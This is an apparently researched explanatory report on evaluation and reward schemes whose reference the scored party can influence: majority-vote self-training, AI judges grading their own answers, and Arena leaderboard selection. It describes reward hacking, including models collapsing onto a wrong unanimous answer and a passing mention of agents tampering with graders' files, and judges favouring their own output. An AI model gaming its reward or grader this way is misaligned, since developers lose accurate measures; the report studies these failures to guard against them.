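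Each of the 50 new rewards would be less than 0.01, so whether they matter depends on how someone uses the score. They would mislead a developer who counts how many programs an agent sped up. In training by reward, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task might reinforce differences that are only noise. But the effect on average scores is tiny. In another analysis, Liu and colleagues set every saving below 1% to zero, and no agent's average changed by more than 0.09 percentage points, while timing the same finished programs again moved an agent's average by about 1.5 points.

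A poorly tuned reference can distort the result more than a slightly mistimed one. Liu and colleagues prepared alternative references by changing only standard settings, not the source code. This alone made GROMACS, a program that simulates molecules, 2.23 times as fast. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had achieved speedups of 2.18 to 2.21 in its three runs on that task, no better than changing the settings. With the tuned references, every agent's average fell by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The leader, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 67.4% to 66.3%.

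## AI models trained against answers chosen by their own majority vote

When a model learns from its own majority vote, its answers determine the reference. Unlike an agent in a speed test, it doesn't have to find a way to interfere with that reference.

Developers use this method when they have questions but no answer key. Answer keys are expensive to write and may not exist for the hardest questions. The model answers each question many times, and developers treat the most common answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct. This is reasonable because a model that is often wrong may still reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

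### One round of training

The best-known version is test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model practises on the questions of a test without seeing the answers. In the set-up used by Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question 64 times, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
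2. The software extracts the final answer from each response and takes the most common one as the pseudo-label.
3. It keeps 32 of the responses and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make the rewarded responses more likely.
5. The adjusted model answers again, and a new vote replaces the old pseudo-label.

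If a₁ to a_N are the final answers and â is the most common of them, the reward for response i is

r_i = 1 if a_i = â, and 0 otherwise

The correct answer does not appear in this formula. The model has 100% of the weight in the reference, like the sole buyer in the first section. That buyer always scored zero, but the model is rewarded for matching the reference, so it can get full marks. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, point out that a model could exploit the vote by answering "0" to every maths problem.

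In practice the method often works. Liao and colleagues report that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. ("1.5B" means 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. Almost all the experiments below use models with 8 billion or fewer, which are small by current standards.)

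### Two cases with 100 responses

Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. The correct answer comes up 45 times, one wrong answer comes up 35 times, and the other 20 responses are all different. The correct answer wins the vote, so training makes it more likely. As a simplification, suppose each round multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5. The odds of the correct answer then go from 45:55 to 67.5:55, which raises its share from 45% to 55% and makes it more likely to win the next vote.

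Now swap the two answers, so that the wrong one has 45 responses and the correct one 35. The arithmetic is the same, but training now raises the wrong answer:

| Rounds of training | Responses that match the vote | Accuracy if the correct answer starts ahead | Accuracy if the wrong answer starts ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45% | 45% | 35% |
| 1 | 55% | 55% | 29% |
| 2 | 65% | 65% | 22% |
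| 5 | 86% | 86% | 9% |
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 1% |

Agreement and average reward each rise at the same rate in both cases. A developer without the answer key could not tell from either number whether the model was improving.

Taking more samples doesn't solve this. With 64 samples and a 45–35 split, the trailing answer would win about one vote in six by luck. With 640 samples, it would win about one in 500. That helps if the trailing answer is wrong, but if it is correct, the extra samples only take away its lucky wins. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version for questions with two possible answers. If the model gives its preferred answer with probability ½ + γ, a vote of m samples picks the other one with probability at most

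e^(−2mγ²)

The vote therefore settles quickly on whatever the model prefers, right or wrong.

### The collapse proposition

Zhang and colleagues state as a proposition that if training maximises the majority-vote reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1. If that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking.

The proposition depends on some strong assumptions. It assumes that each possible answer to each question has its own adjustable number, so training on one question has no effect on any other. It also assumes that training moves in very small steps without random noise. Many training set-ups penalise a model for drifting from its original version, and the proposition assumes this penalty is too weak to matter. The vote also has to pick the model's most likely answer, which a small sample may not do.

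In the same paper, however, training with majority voting raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 63.6% to 67.8%, slightly above the 67.4% that one of the standard methods reached with true answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that performance under majority voting collapsed as training went on.

### When agreement rises and accuracy does not

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME25, the 30 problems of a 2025 American mathematics competition, with 32 samples per problem. The pseudo-labels, which were the samples' majority answers, were almost all wrong throughout. Agreement among the samples climbed towards 100%, while accuracy fell to zero.

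But the model's accuracy could not have fallen much, because it started at 0.8%, or about eight correct responses out of 960. The result shows that a model can become unanimous without learning anything, but it is weak evidence that voting destroys abilities a model already has.

There is better evidence for that in the same paper's results on the maths questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of a widely used exam-style test suite. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after TTRL:

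| Model | MATH-500 before | MATH-500 after | MMLU-Pro maths before | MMLU-Pro maths after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 50.7 | 62.3 | 39.5 | 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.5 | 70.9 | 53.6 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.0 | 79.5 | 72.4 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 73.2 | 77.9 | 55.2 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 40.3 | 57.4 | 43.5 | collapsed |

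All five models improved on MATH-500, but only the two that started highest improved on MMLU-Pro. This may be because MMLU-Pro is multiple choice, with up to ten options. On an open question, wrong answers can be spread over many numbers, so a correct answer with 30% of the responses may well win the vote. With ten options, wrong answers are more likely to concentrate on one. The smallest model's final score of 10.9% is close to chance. A model that always chose the same letter would get about the same score, and would receive the full reward because its answers would always match the majority.

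Accuracy can also stall instead of falling. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, another set of 30 problems, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with voting. Soon after it reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy levelled off. Voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while true answers raised it to 62.7%. The model trained on the true answers was tested on the same 30 problems and could have memorised them, so 62.7% isn't a fair target for voting.

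### Why wrong votes can still train a model well

The collapse proposition treats each question separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for every question. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that sharing parameters makes wrong votes much less harmful than they look.

In Wilson and colleagues' main training run, each step covered 256 questions with 16 responses each. The algorithm calculated how each question's rewards would change the parameters, added up these changes for half of the questions and updated the model, then did the same for the other half. In batches of 64 or more, they found that one question contributed less than 1% of the change in its own answers. A wrong pseudo-label therefore has little effect on its own question, and matters mainly if many wrong pseudo-labels push the model in the same direction.

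For example, suppose 100 questions each push the model one unit north, and 30 of them have wrong labels that each add a one-unit push in some other direction. If those directions are random, the 30 errors mostly cancel, leaving a push of about √30, or 5.5 units, compared with 100 units north. If they all point east, they add up to 30 units. With 10,000 questions and 3,000 wrong labels, random errors leave a push of about 55 units, compared with 10,000 north, but errors that all point east add up to 3,000 units, which is still 30% of the northward push.

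Real questions don't all push north, because most of each question's push is specific to that question. Let ρ be the average alignment between the pushes that true answers produce on different questions, which was about 0.02 in the main model. If a fraction ε of the B questions in a batch have wrong labels, and the errors are unrelated and about as large as the true pushes, the sideways part of the update relative to the true update is

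√(ε ÷ (1 + (B − 1)ρ))

With 40% of labels wrong, this is 0.26 for a batch of 256 and 0.52 for a batch of 24.

Wilson and colleagues tested whether the errors are unrelated. In five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, they compared the updates that votes and true answers would produce from the same responses. After correcting for chance variation in which questions were in the batch, they estimated the cosine between the two updates at 1.00 to 1.01, where 1 means the same direction. The uncertainty ranges all included 1, although their lower ends for the Llama models were between 0.92 and 0.94.

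They also corrupted the true rewards. Flipping 20% of them at random left the update's direction unchanged. Flipping the same share by a rule that marked the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong responses correct reduced the cosine to 0.29. When the rule flipped 31%, the cosine was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. This is good evidence that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number.

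The main model also improved on questions where its vote was wrong. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 questions had a wrong majority, and the update still increased expected accuracy on 82% of them. By step 20, 13 of 66 hard test problems that started with a wrong majority had a correct one, about three times as many as expected by chance. Almost none of these problems were in the training data.

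Training on true answers still produced a better model. On MATH-500, voting raised the accuracy of a single response by 23.7 percentage points, about 90% of the 26.2-point gain from true answers. But voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, since the accuracy of the majority answer across 64 responses rose only from 74.7% to 77.2%. It reached 84.5% with true answers.

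These results probably don't conflict with the collapse on AIME25, because the conditions there were about as bad for cancellation as they could be. Wang and colleagues used batches of 24 and went through the same 30 problems 240 times, so the same errors could build up. Wilson and colleagues also based their main comparison on questions where some responses were right and others wrong. If every response is wrong, training on true answers produces no update, but training on a vote still does. When they added such one-sided questions for Qwen3-4B-Base, the estimated direction hardly changed, but the sideways part of the update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 of the size of the true update. Nearly every AIME25 question is one-sided for a model that gets 0.8% of them right. Small batches can't be the whole explanation, though, since Wang and colleagues used batches of 32 on MATH-500 and all five models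 improved.

The evidence for cancellation over a whole training run is also limited. Wilson and colleagues trained only Qwen3-4B-Base, for 26 steps, and they note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The errors from different steps were very slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.40 for the true updates. This overlap is small over nine steps but could matter over hundreds.

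### GRPO's group average moves too

Many of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training by reward, which has a moving reference of its own. It compares each response with the average reward of all the responses to the same question. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula as

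advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. As the model improves, the average reward rises, so a correct response has a smaller advantage.

This reference is much less dangerous than the majority vote. Take the second case above, where 35 of 100 responses are correct and 45 share a wrong answer, and leave out the division for now:

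| Responses | Reward from the true answer | Advantage | Reward from the vote | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 correct | 1 | +0.65 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 45 with the common wrong answer | 0 | −0.35 | 1 | +0.55 |
| 20 others | 0 | −0.35 | 0 | −0.45 |

The vote reverses the order because it changes the rewards. The average can't do that. If b is the average, then for any two responses i and j

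(r_i − b) − (r_j − b) = r_i − r_j

so b cancels, and the response with the higher reward stays ahead however far the average moves.

Subtracting a fixed b doesn't change the expected update either. It shifts every response's reward by the same amount, and because the probabilities of all possible responses always sum to 1, the effects of that shift cancel on average.

Strictly, this argument requires b not to depend on the response that the algorithm is scoring, and GRPO's average includes that response. With n responses, let M be the average reward of the other n − 1. Then

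r_i − b = (1 − 1/n)(r_i − M)

This is the same factor of 1 − w that applied to the fuel buyer in the first section, with an own weight w of 1/n. In GRPO with 16 responses, it shrinks every advantage by about 6%, which has much the same effect as slightly smaller training steps.

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts, but not the order of the responses to it. If 8 of 16 responses get the reward, each of them has an advantage of 0.5 before the division and 1.0 after it. If only one does, its advantage goes from 0.94 to 3.87, so questions with lopsided rewards gain weight. With majority voting this can hurt, because if 15 responses share a wrong answer and one is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of −3.87. Wilson and colleagues found that the division made little difference across a whole batch, changing their estimated cosine by at most 0.01.

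If all the responses to a question get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the update. So once all of a model's responses give the same wrong answer, training on that question does not move the model towards the right one.

### Checking answers with tools

Liao and colleagues tried to bring in evidence from outside the vote. A second language model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program, runs it and compares the result with the response's answer. Responses that pass get five votes instead of one. In the case with 45 wrong and 35 correct responses, the correct answer would win if it had at least three more passing responses than the wrong answer.

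With this check, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% for plain voting. That five-point gain is only one and a half problems out of 30, although each score is an average over 16 evaluations. The gain on MATH-500 was 1.6 points, less than the variation between runs. But checked voting beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test, which is unlikely to be luck. It can also save computing time. With 16 responses per question, it scored 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% less text than plain voting with 64.

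The check made a much bigger difference on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Plain voting reduced accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while checked voting raised it to 78.5%. This may be because the software tested the solution against the statements in the puzzle. A Python program based on the model's own reasoning can catch an arithmetic error, but if the model misread the problem, the program may well repeat the mistake.

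The checker was right only about 73% of the time. Extra votes worked better than throwing out every response that failed the check, including many correct ones. A very weak checker, with 0.5 billion parameters, made the pseudo-labels less stable than plain voting did. Having the model check its own responses risks the self-preference seen in AI judges, but the model still scored 16.7% on AIME 2024, slightly above plain voting.

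### Adjusting for how many responses agree

Without a tool, developers can at least use the size of the majority. Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, found that the most common answer was much less likely to be correct when few responses agreed on it. Their method makes three changes to plain voting:

- Every answer counts as a possible pseudo-label, with more weight for more common ones.
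- If even the most common answer has too few votes, all the responses get a reward of zero and an extra penalty.
- Questions on which the original model showed little agreement count for less throughout training.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 maths questions and measured its average accuracy on six test suites:

| Training method | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 38.0% |
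| Plain majority vote | 42.2% |
| Majority vote, only on questions with high agreement | 42.8% |
| Majority vote with labels calculated in advance | 43.1% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| True answers | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN almost matched training against true answers, but only because it did better on two suites that include science questions. On the four maths suites it averaged 46.1%, compared with 49.0% for training against true answers. It also can't favour a correct answer that trails a wrong one 35 to 45 in the vote, because it always gives the more common answer more weight.

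Yang and colleagues, who had tracked agreement on AIME 2024, instead give less weight to questions on which the model produces very few different answers, to stop it from settling too early. Their method raised Qwen2.5-7B from 52.3% to 56.5% on AMC, an easier competition, and from 22.1% to 23.5% on AIME 2024. It also weights votes by the model's confidence, so the penalty may not account for all of the gain. The two approaches address different risks. A weak majority is more likely to be wrong, while a near-unanimous one leaves the model little chance to correct itself if it is wrong.

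Calculating the labels in advance would stop the model from moving its own reference during training, but in Yu and colleagues' comparison this gained less than one percentage point over plain voting. Old votes can also be a worse guide for a model that has since changed. When Wilson and colleagues relabelled one batch from late in training with the original model's votes, these were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% correct compared with 35%). However, they produced only 63% of the update that true answers would have produced, compared with 98% for the current votes.

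Wang and colleagues' remedy makes smaller updates when the majority is weak and replays earlier unanimous answers if a later vote contradicts them. With this remedy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 39.5% to 45.3% on the MMLU-Pro maths questions, where plain voting had cut its accuracy to 10.9%. They report matching or beating the best rival method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but that count includes two on AIME25 in which every method collapsed, including their own. One of those was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose votes on AIME25 became increasingly unanimous while staying wrong, and the remedy does not make smaller updates when the majority is strong.

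## AI models graded by AI judges, AI-written references and rival models

Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to count, such as a number or a letter. For longer work, such as medical advice or a summary, developers often use a language model as the grader, known as an AI judge, which is much cheaper than a person. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 for two AI judges to score 2,000 answers and estimated that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500.

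A model or its developer can influence the model's grade in three ways that don't involve tampering with the grader's files as some agents did in speed tests. The judge may be the same model or one from the same family (models that one developer built along similar lines). The model may have written the reference answer or the criteria the judge applies. Or the score may depend on which rival models are in the comparison.

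### Grading against a list of criteria

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than they deserve. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether it disappears when the judge only has to answer yes or no to specific criteria. They used 12 models from five families, and each model answered questions and judged all the models' answers.

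Two of the study's three test suites had criteria that software could check. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems with automatic tests. Pombal and colleagues counted how often the judge passed an answer on a criterion that the answer had failed. They divided the judge's error rate on its own answers by its average error rate on answers from other model families. If a judge wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of other families' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

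On IFEval the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On LiveCodeBench it was significantly above 1 for eight. Although 97% of GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench were correct, its ratio was 20, partly because it rarely passed other models' failures.

A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all 12 judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was about 14 in the hardest group, 15 in the next, 7 in the third and zero in the easiest. Difficulty therefore explains only part of the effect.

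The third suite, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and human-written grading criteria, many of them subjective. After scores were adjusted for each judge's general leniency, the most extreme results were from GPT-5, which gave itself almost 5 points out of 100 more than a panel of five models did, and the small Gemma 3 4B, which gave itself almost 11 more. Five of the 12 judges gave themselves lower scores than the panel did, and both Llama models were less likely to mark their own failures as passes than failures by models from other families.

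### Medical answers ranked by eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found a more consistent pattern. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family, answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question on five criteria and ranked them, without seeing which model had written each one. The study covers 13,760 judgments, including those from follow-up tests and simulated consultations.

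Its main measure holds the answer fixed and changes the judge:

rank bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the rank bias is 2 places. The average bias was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. In the simulated consultations, the average bias was 0.53 to 0.62 places, depending on how much of the conversation the judges saw.

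Measuring the effect by rank slightly inflates it, because a judge that moves its own answer up also moves others down. If all eight judges did this equally, a shift of about 1.07 places would be measured as 1.22.

Ansari and colleagues also report how often each judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's, and how much higher it scored that answer than the other judges did. The three measures often disagree:

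| Judge | Own answer ranked above a competitor's | Extra score for own answer (0–5 scale) | Rank bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | +0.02 | +0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | −0.75 | +2.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | +0.32 | +2.94 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30.2% | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.00 | +0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 almost always put its own answers first, but the other judges also rated them best, and its scores for them almost exactly matched theirs. A model that gives its own answers high scores may therefore be correct rather than biased. A model can also favor its own answers without putting them first. Qwen 3.5 122B usually ranked its answers below its competitors', but still higher than the other judges ranked them.

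Rank bias also has a weakness, because it can understate a judge's preference for its own answers when the other judges already rank them highly. The figures suggest that the other judges placed Opus's answers at about 2.0 on average, so Opus could rank them at most about one place higher. Its rank bias of 0.97 is close to that maximum, so a stronger preference would hardly have shown.

Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the bias, which averaged 1.24 places on 200 questions with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. Removing the five criteria also made little difference. The judges probably respond to style or content that they would have produced themselves. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that a model ranks its own work differently than other judges do, but not which ranking is right.

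Yang and colleagues used a different control and found that models can be biased for or against their own answers. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models to 100 everyday questions, and selected pairs with nearly equal scores. They then compared how often each model chose its own answer with a baseline of how often it chose a given answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. These results depend on the two AI judges correctly identifying equally good answers. Human experts agreed with the judges about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases.

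### How much is left after comparing wrong answers

An AI judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell a good solution from a bad one. It will then guess and sometimes choose its own wrong answer, which looks like self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, measured how much of the apparent bias comes from such guesses.

One study used questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or worse than another model's. The judge chose between its answer and the better one, then between the better one and an answer from a third model that had also failed. Suppose the judge chooses its own bad answer 40% of the time and the third model's bad answer 36% of the time. Earlier studies would have counted the full 40% as self-preference, but only 4 percentage points depend on who wrote the answer.

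This control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference across 37,448 comparisons, which repeated the methods of four earlier studies with 16 models. In 44% of the experiments, the judge had no bias left or favoured the other model's bad answer.

Some models kept much more bias than the average. On MMLU, the original version of MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 percentage points of this remained after the comparison. The much larger Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time, and 19.3 points remained. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, which matters because developers usually want a strong model as the judge. Most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested are several generations old. If some of the substitute answers came from models in the judge's own family, the comparison may also have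 removed some real preference for that family.

Ansari and colleagues' 1.22 places shouldn't be cut by 89.6%, because the two studies control for different things. Suppose a model believes a wrong drug dose, recommends it, and then approves it as a judge. Ansari and colleagues would count this as bias if the other judges objected, but Roytburg and colleagues would not if the model also approved the same dose in another model's answer. Either way, the inflated grade is a problem for someone choosing a medical model. Pombal and colleagues' ratio is closer to Roytburg's control, because it compares a judge's mistakes about its own failures with its mistakes about other models' failures.

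### What a reference answer changes

A judge might rely less on its own preferences if it is given a good answer to compare with. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tested this with image captions. Twelve models each captioned 4,500 photographs and scored all the captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

The references had mixed effects on self-preference, which Koyama and colleagues measure in standard deviations after adjusting for caption quality and how generous each judge is. Self-preference fell clearly for four models, including GPT-4o (from 1.08 to 0.55), and rose clearly for four others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (from 1.84 to 2.64). Some of the increases may come from the scale. If the references made the judges agree more, the standard deviation would shrink, and the same preference in raw points would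 look larger.

Those references came from people. If a model writes the reference instead, its own answers have an advantage. Suppose a developer's model writes a reference treatment plan that leaves out a necessary blood test. If the model's own answer also leaves out the test, it will match the reference on that point, while a rival's answer that includes the test may lose marks. The same can happen if the model drafts a checklist of criteria, since it will tend to list what it would have said itself. Even an impartial judge using that reference or checklist would pass on the advantage.

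Pombal and colleagues' HealthBench results show how an AI-made reference can also hide bias. HealthBench had no official verdict on each criterion, so they used the majority vote of five models, one from each family. A judge's own family had one of the five votes that decided whether the judge was wrong. When they left the judge or its family out of the vote, the ratio for GPT-oss-120B, an open OpenAI model, rose from 1.00 to between 1.26 and 1.30, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to almost 1.7. The effect was similar for the fuel buyer in the first section, whose own weight in the average partly hid its shortfall.

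### Mixed panels and outside judges

Adding judges from other families reduces each model's weight in the verdict. On LiveCodeBench, Pombal and colleagues had five judges, including GPT-5, decide by majority vote. The panel wrongly passed GPT-5's failures 4.2 times as often as those of other families, compared with 20 times as often when GPT-5 judged alone. On IFEval, the changes were small and not statistically significant.

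The remaining 4.2 is high for a panel on which GPT-5 has only one vote. Some of GPT-5's mistakes were probably hard for any judge to see. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the panel shares. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the number of families they came from.

Koyama and colleagues combined five models into a judging panel and used human ratings to set their weights. The panel's bias towards GPT-4o's captions was 0.23, compared with 1.08 when GPT-4o judged its own captions. For all 12 models, the panel favoured a model's captions less than the model itself did. The panel agreed with human ratings slightly better than GPT-4o did on one test set and slightly worse on another.

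A judge with no answers of its own in the comparison may still favour models related to it. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family, including their own answers, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Koyama and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 favoured two successors that reused parts of its training data or design.

Changing the question judges are asked can also reduce bias. Yang and colleagues asked judges to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the result. This reduced bias by an average of 31.5% among the models with large biases.

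### How a copy of one model changes two others' ratings

Even with perfect judges, a model's rating can depend on its opponents. The Elo system, which chess players use, turns wins and losses into ratings. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, it predicts that the first will win with probability

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 100 points means about 64%. The system assumes that a single number can describe each player's strength.

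Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give an example where this fails. Model A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time, and C beats A 90% of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. All three have a rating of zero. Then someone enters an identical second copy of C:

| Model | Average win rate with one C | Rating with one C | Average win rate with two Cs | Rating with two Cs |
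| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 50% | 0 | 37% | −63 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 63% | +63 |
| C | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |

(If every pair plays equally often, an exact fit to these win rates gives about −72 and +72, but the effect is the same.) Neither A nor B has changed. B's rating rose because it now has another opponent that it usually beats, and A's fell because it now has another that usually beats it. The new ratings imply that B would beat A about 67% of the time, but it actually wins only 10%.

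A developer could exploit this by entering extra models that its main model beats unusually easily. The tactic works only to the extent that results are circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. If a single number described each model's strength, adding a copy of a model would not change the long-run ratings. Balduzzi and colleagues cite a real example of circular results. One version of the Go program AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time.

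Their alternative, Nash averaging, is based on a game in which two players each choose a mix of models to compete against the other's mix. It finds a mix that no other can beat on average and rates every model against it. In the example, the mix is one-third each of A, B and C. When the second C arrives, the two copies share C's third, so all the ratings stay at zero. But a small change in the results can change the mix abruptly, and whoever runs the ranking can no longer choose how much each opponent counts.

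### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It calculates ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same kind of win probability as Elo. Because only people vote, a model can't vote for itself, but its developer can choose which version to enter.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a small group of companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of their preferred one. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most, and one company tested 27 private versions. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions on the real site and found that doing so could give a systematic advantage even when the models were identical or nearly identical.

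By a rough calculation, luck could add about 20 points to the best version's score. With 1,000 votes against an evenly matched opponent, a rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of ten identical models would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. A gain of 100 points would require versions that really differ. Picking the best of those would be legitimate if the company released it, but misleading if it released a different one.

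That happened with Meta's Llama 4 in April 2025. The site's operator said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator added the public version of the model to the site and promised to change its rules.

The operator, then called LMArena and now Arena, rejected the study's 100-point figure. It also said that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the study's figure was 8.8% because it had left out models such as Llama and Gemma. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that every company could test several versions and that the bias from choosing the best score disappears quickly. The claim about bias is plausible when the best score came from luck, because new votes after the release gradually outweigh the lucky ones, but it doesn't apply to a version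 that the company never releases.

Arena's rules, last updated on 30 April 2026, address that problem. A company can have a model's score published before release if it confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The model must be publicly available within two weeks of the score. If it isn't, or if the two versions turn out to differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena can retest it. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, also requires the company to give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

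Arena still shows visitors unreleased models under codenames and presents this as a way for the public to influence which ones move forward. A company can therefore still test many versions privately and release the one voters like best. The score will belong to a real product, though the company may have tuned the product to win votes.

In October 2026, Arena also began using an AI judge for part of its separate Agent Arena leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. The judge decides whether a failed command was the agent's fault. It replaced simple rules that had sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures. The judge is probably more accurate, but unlike fixed rules, it could favour agents from its own model family.

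## What caps, fixed baselines and independent sources change

Arena's release rule makes it harder to obtain a misleading score. Other protections leave the score open to influence but reduce what a party can gain by influencing it. We can compare them using the fuel company from the first section, which pays $98 a unit against a reference of $100 and keeps half of the saving. If it buys a million units, the reference R is $100 million, its cost C is $98 million and its reward is $1 million.

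Suppose the company does something that changes R by ΔR and C by ΔC. With a share of s, its reward changes by

s(ΔR − ΔC)

and the amount its customers pay, including the reward, changes by

s × ΔR + (1 − s) × ΔC

*A Hard Look at Incentive Mechanisms for Natural Gas Procurement* (Costello and Wilson, 2006) derives both formulas in its review of US schemes like SoCalGas's. If the company's actions don't affect R, anything that raises its reward also helps its customers. If they do affect R, even a real saving can hurt customers. Suppose the company's share is 75%, and it cuts C by $1 million in a way that also raises R by $1 million. Its reward rises by $1.5 million, and its customers pay $0.5 million more. If its share were below 50%, they would pay less.

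### Caps, shares and tolerance bands

A payout cap, a smaller share and a tolerance band all work on the measured saving, R − C, so they treat a higher reference exactly like a lower cost. The table shows the company's reward, in millions of dollars, for different measured savings:

| Rule | Saving of $1m | Saving of $2m | Saving of $3m | Saving of $4m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the saving | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
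| One-fifth of the saving | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Half, with a cap of $1.5m | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half of any saving above $2m | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half of the whole saving, but only if it exceeds $2m | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The company starts with a measured saving of $2 million. Raising R by $1 million earns it another $0.5 million with or without the cap. Beyond that, the cap stops the reward from growing, which limits what customers can lose to manipulation but also removes the reward for further real improvement. A company with a measured saving of $4 million could let its costs rise by $1 million without losing any of its reward, and its customers would pay the whole increase.

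Caps are most useful where one trick can have an enormous effect, as in the program speed tests. They have no effect if they are set so high that results stay below them anyway, as California's award cap was in SoCalGas's Year 31.

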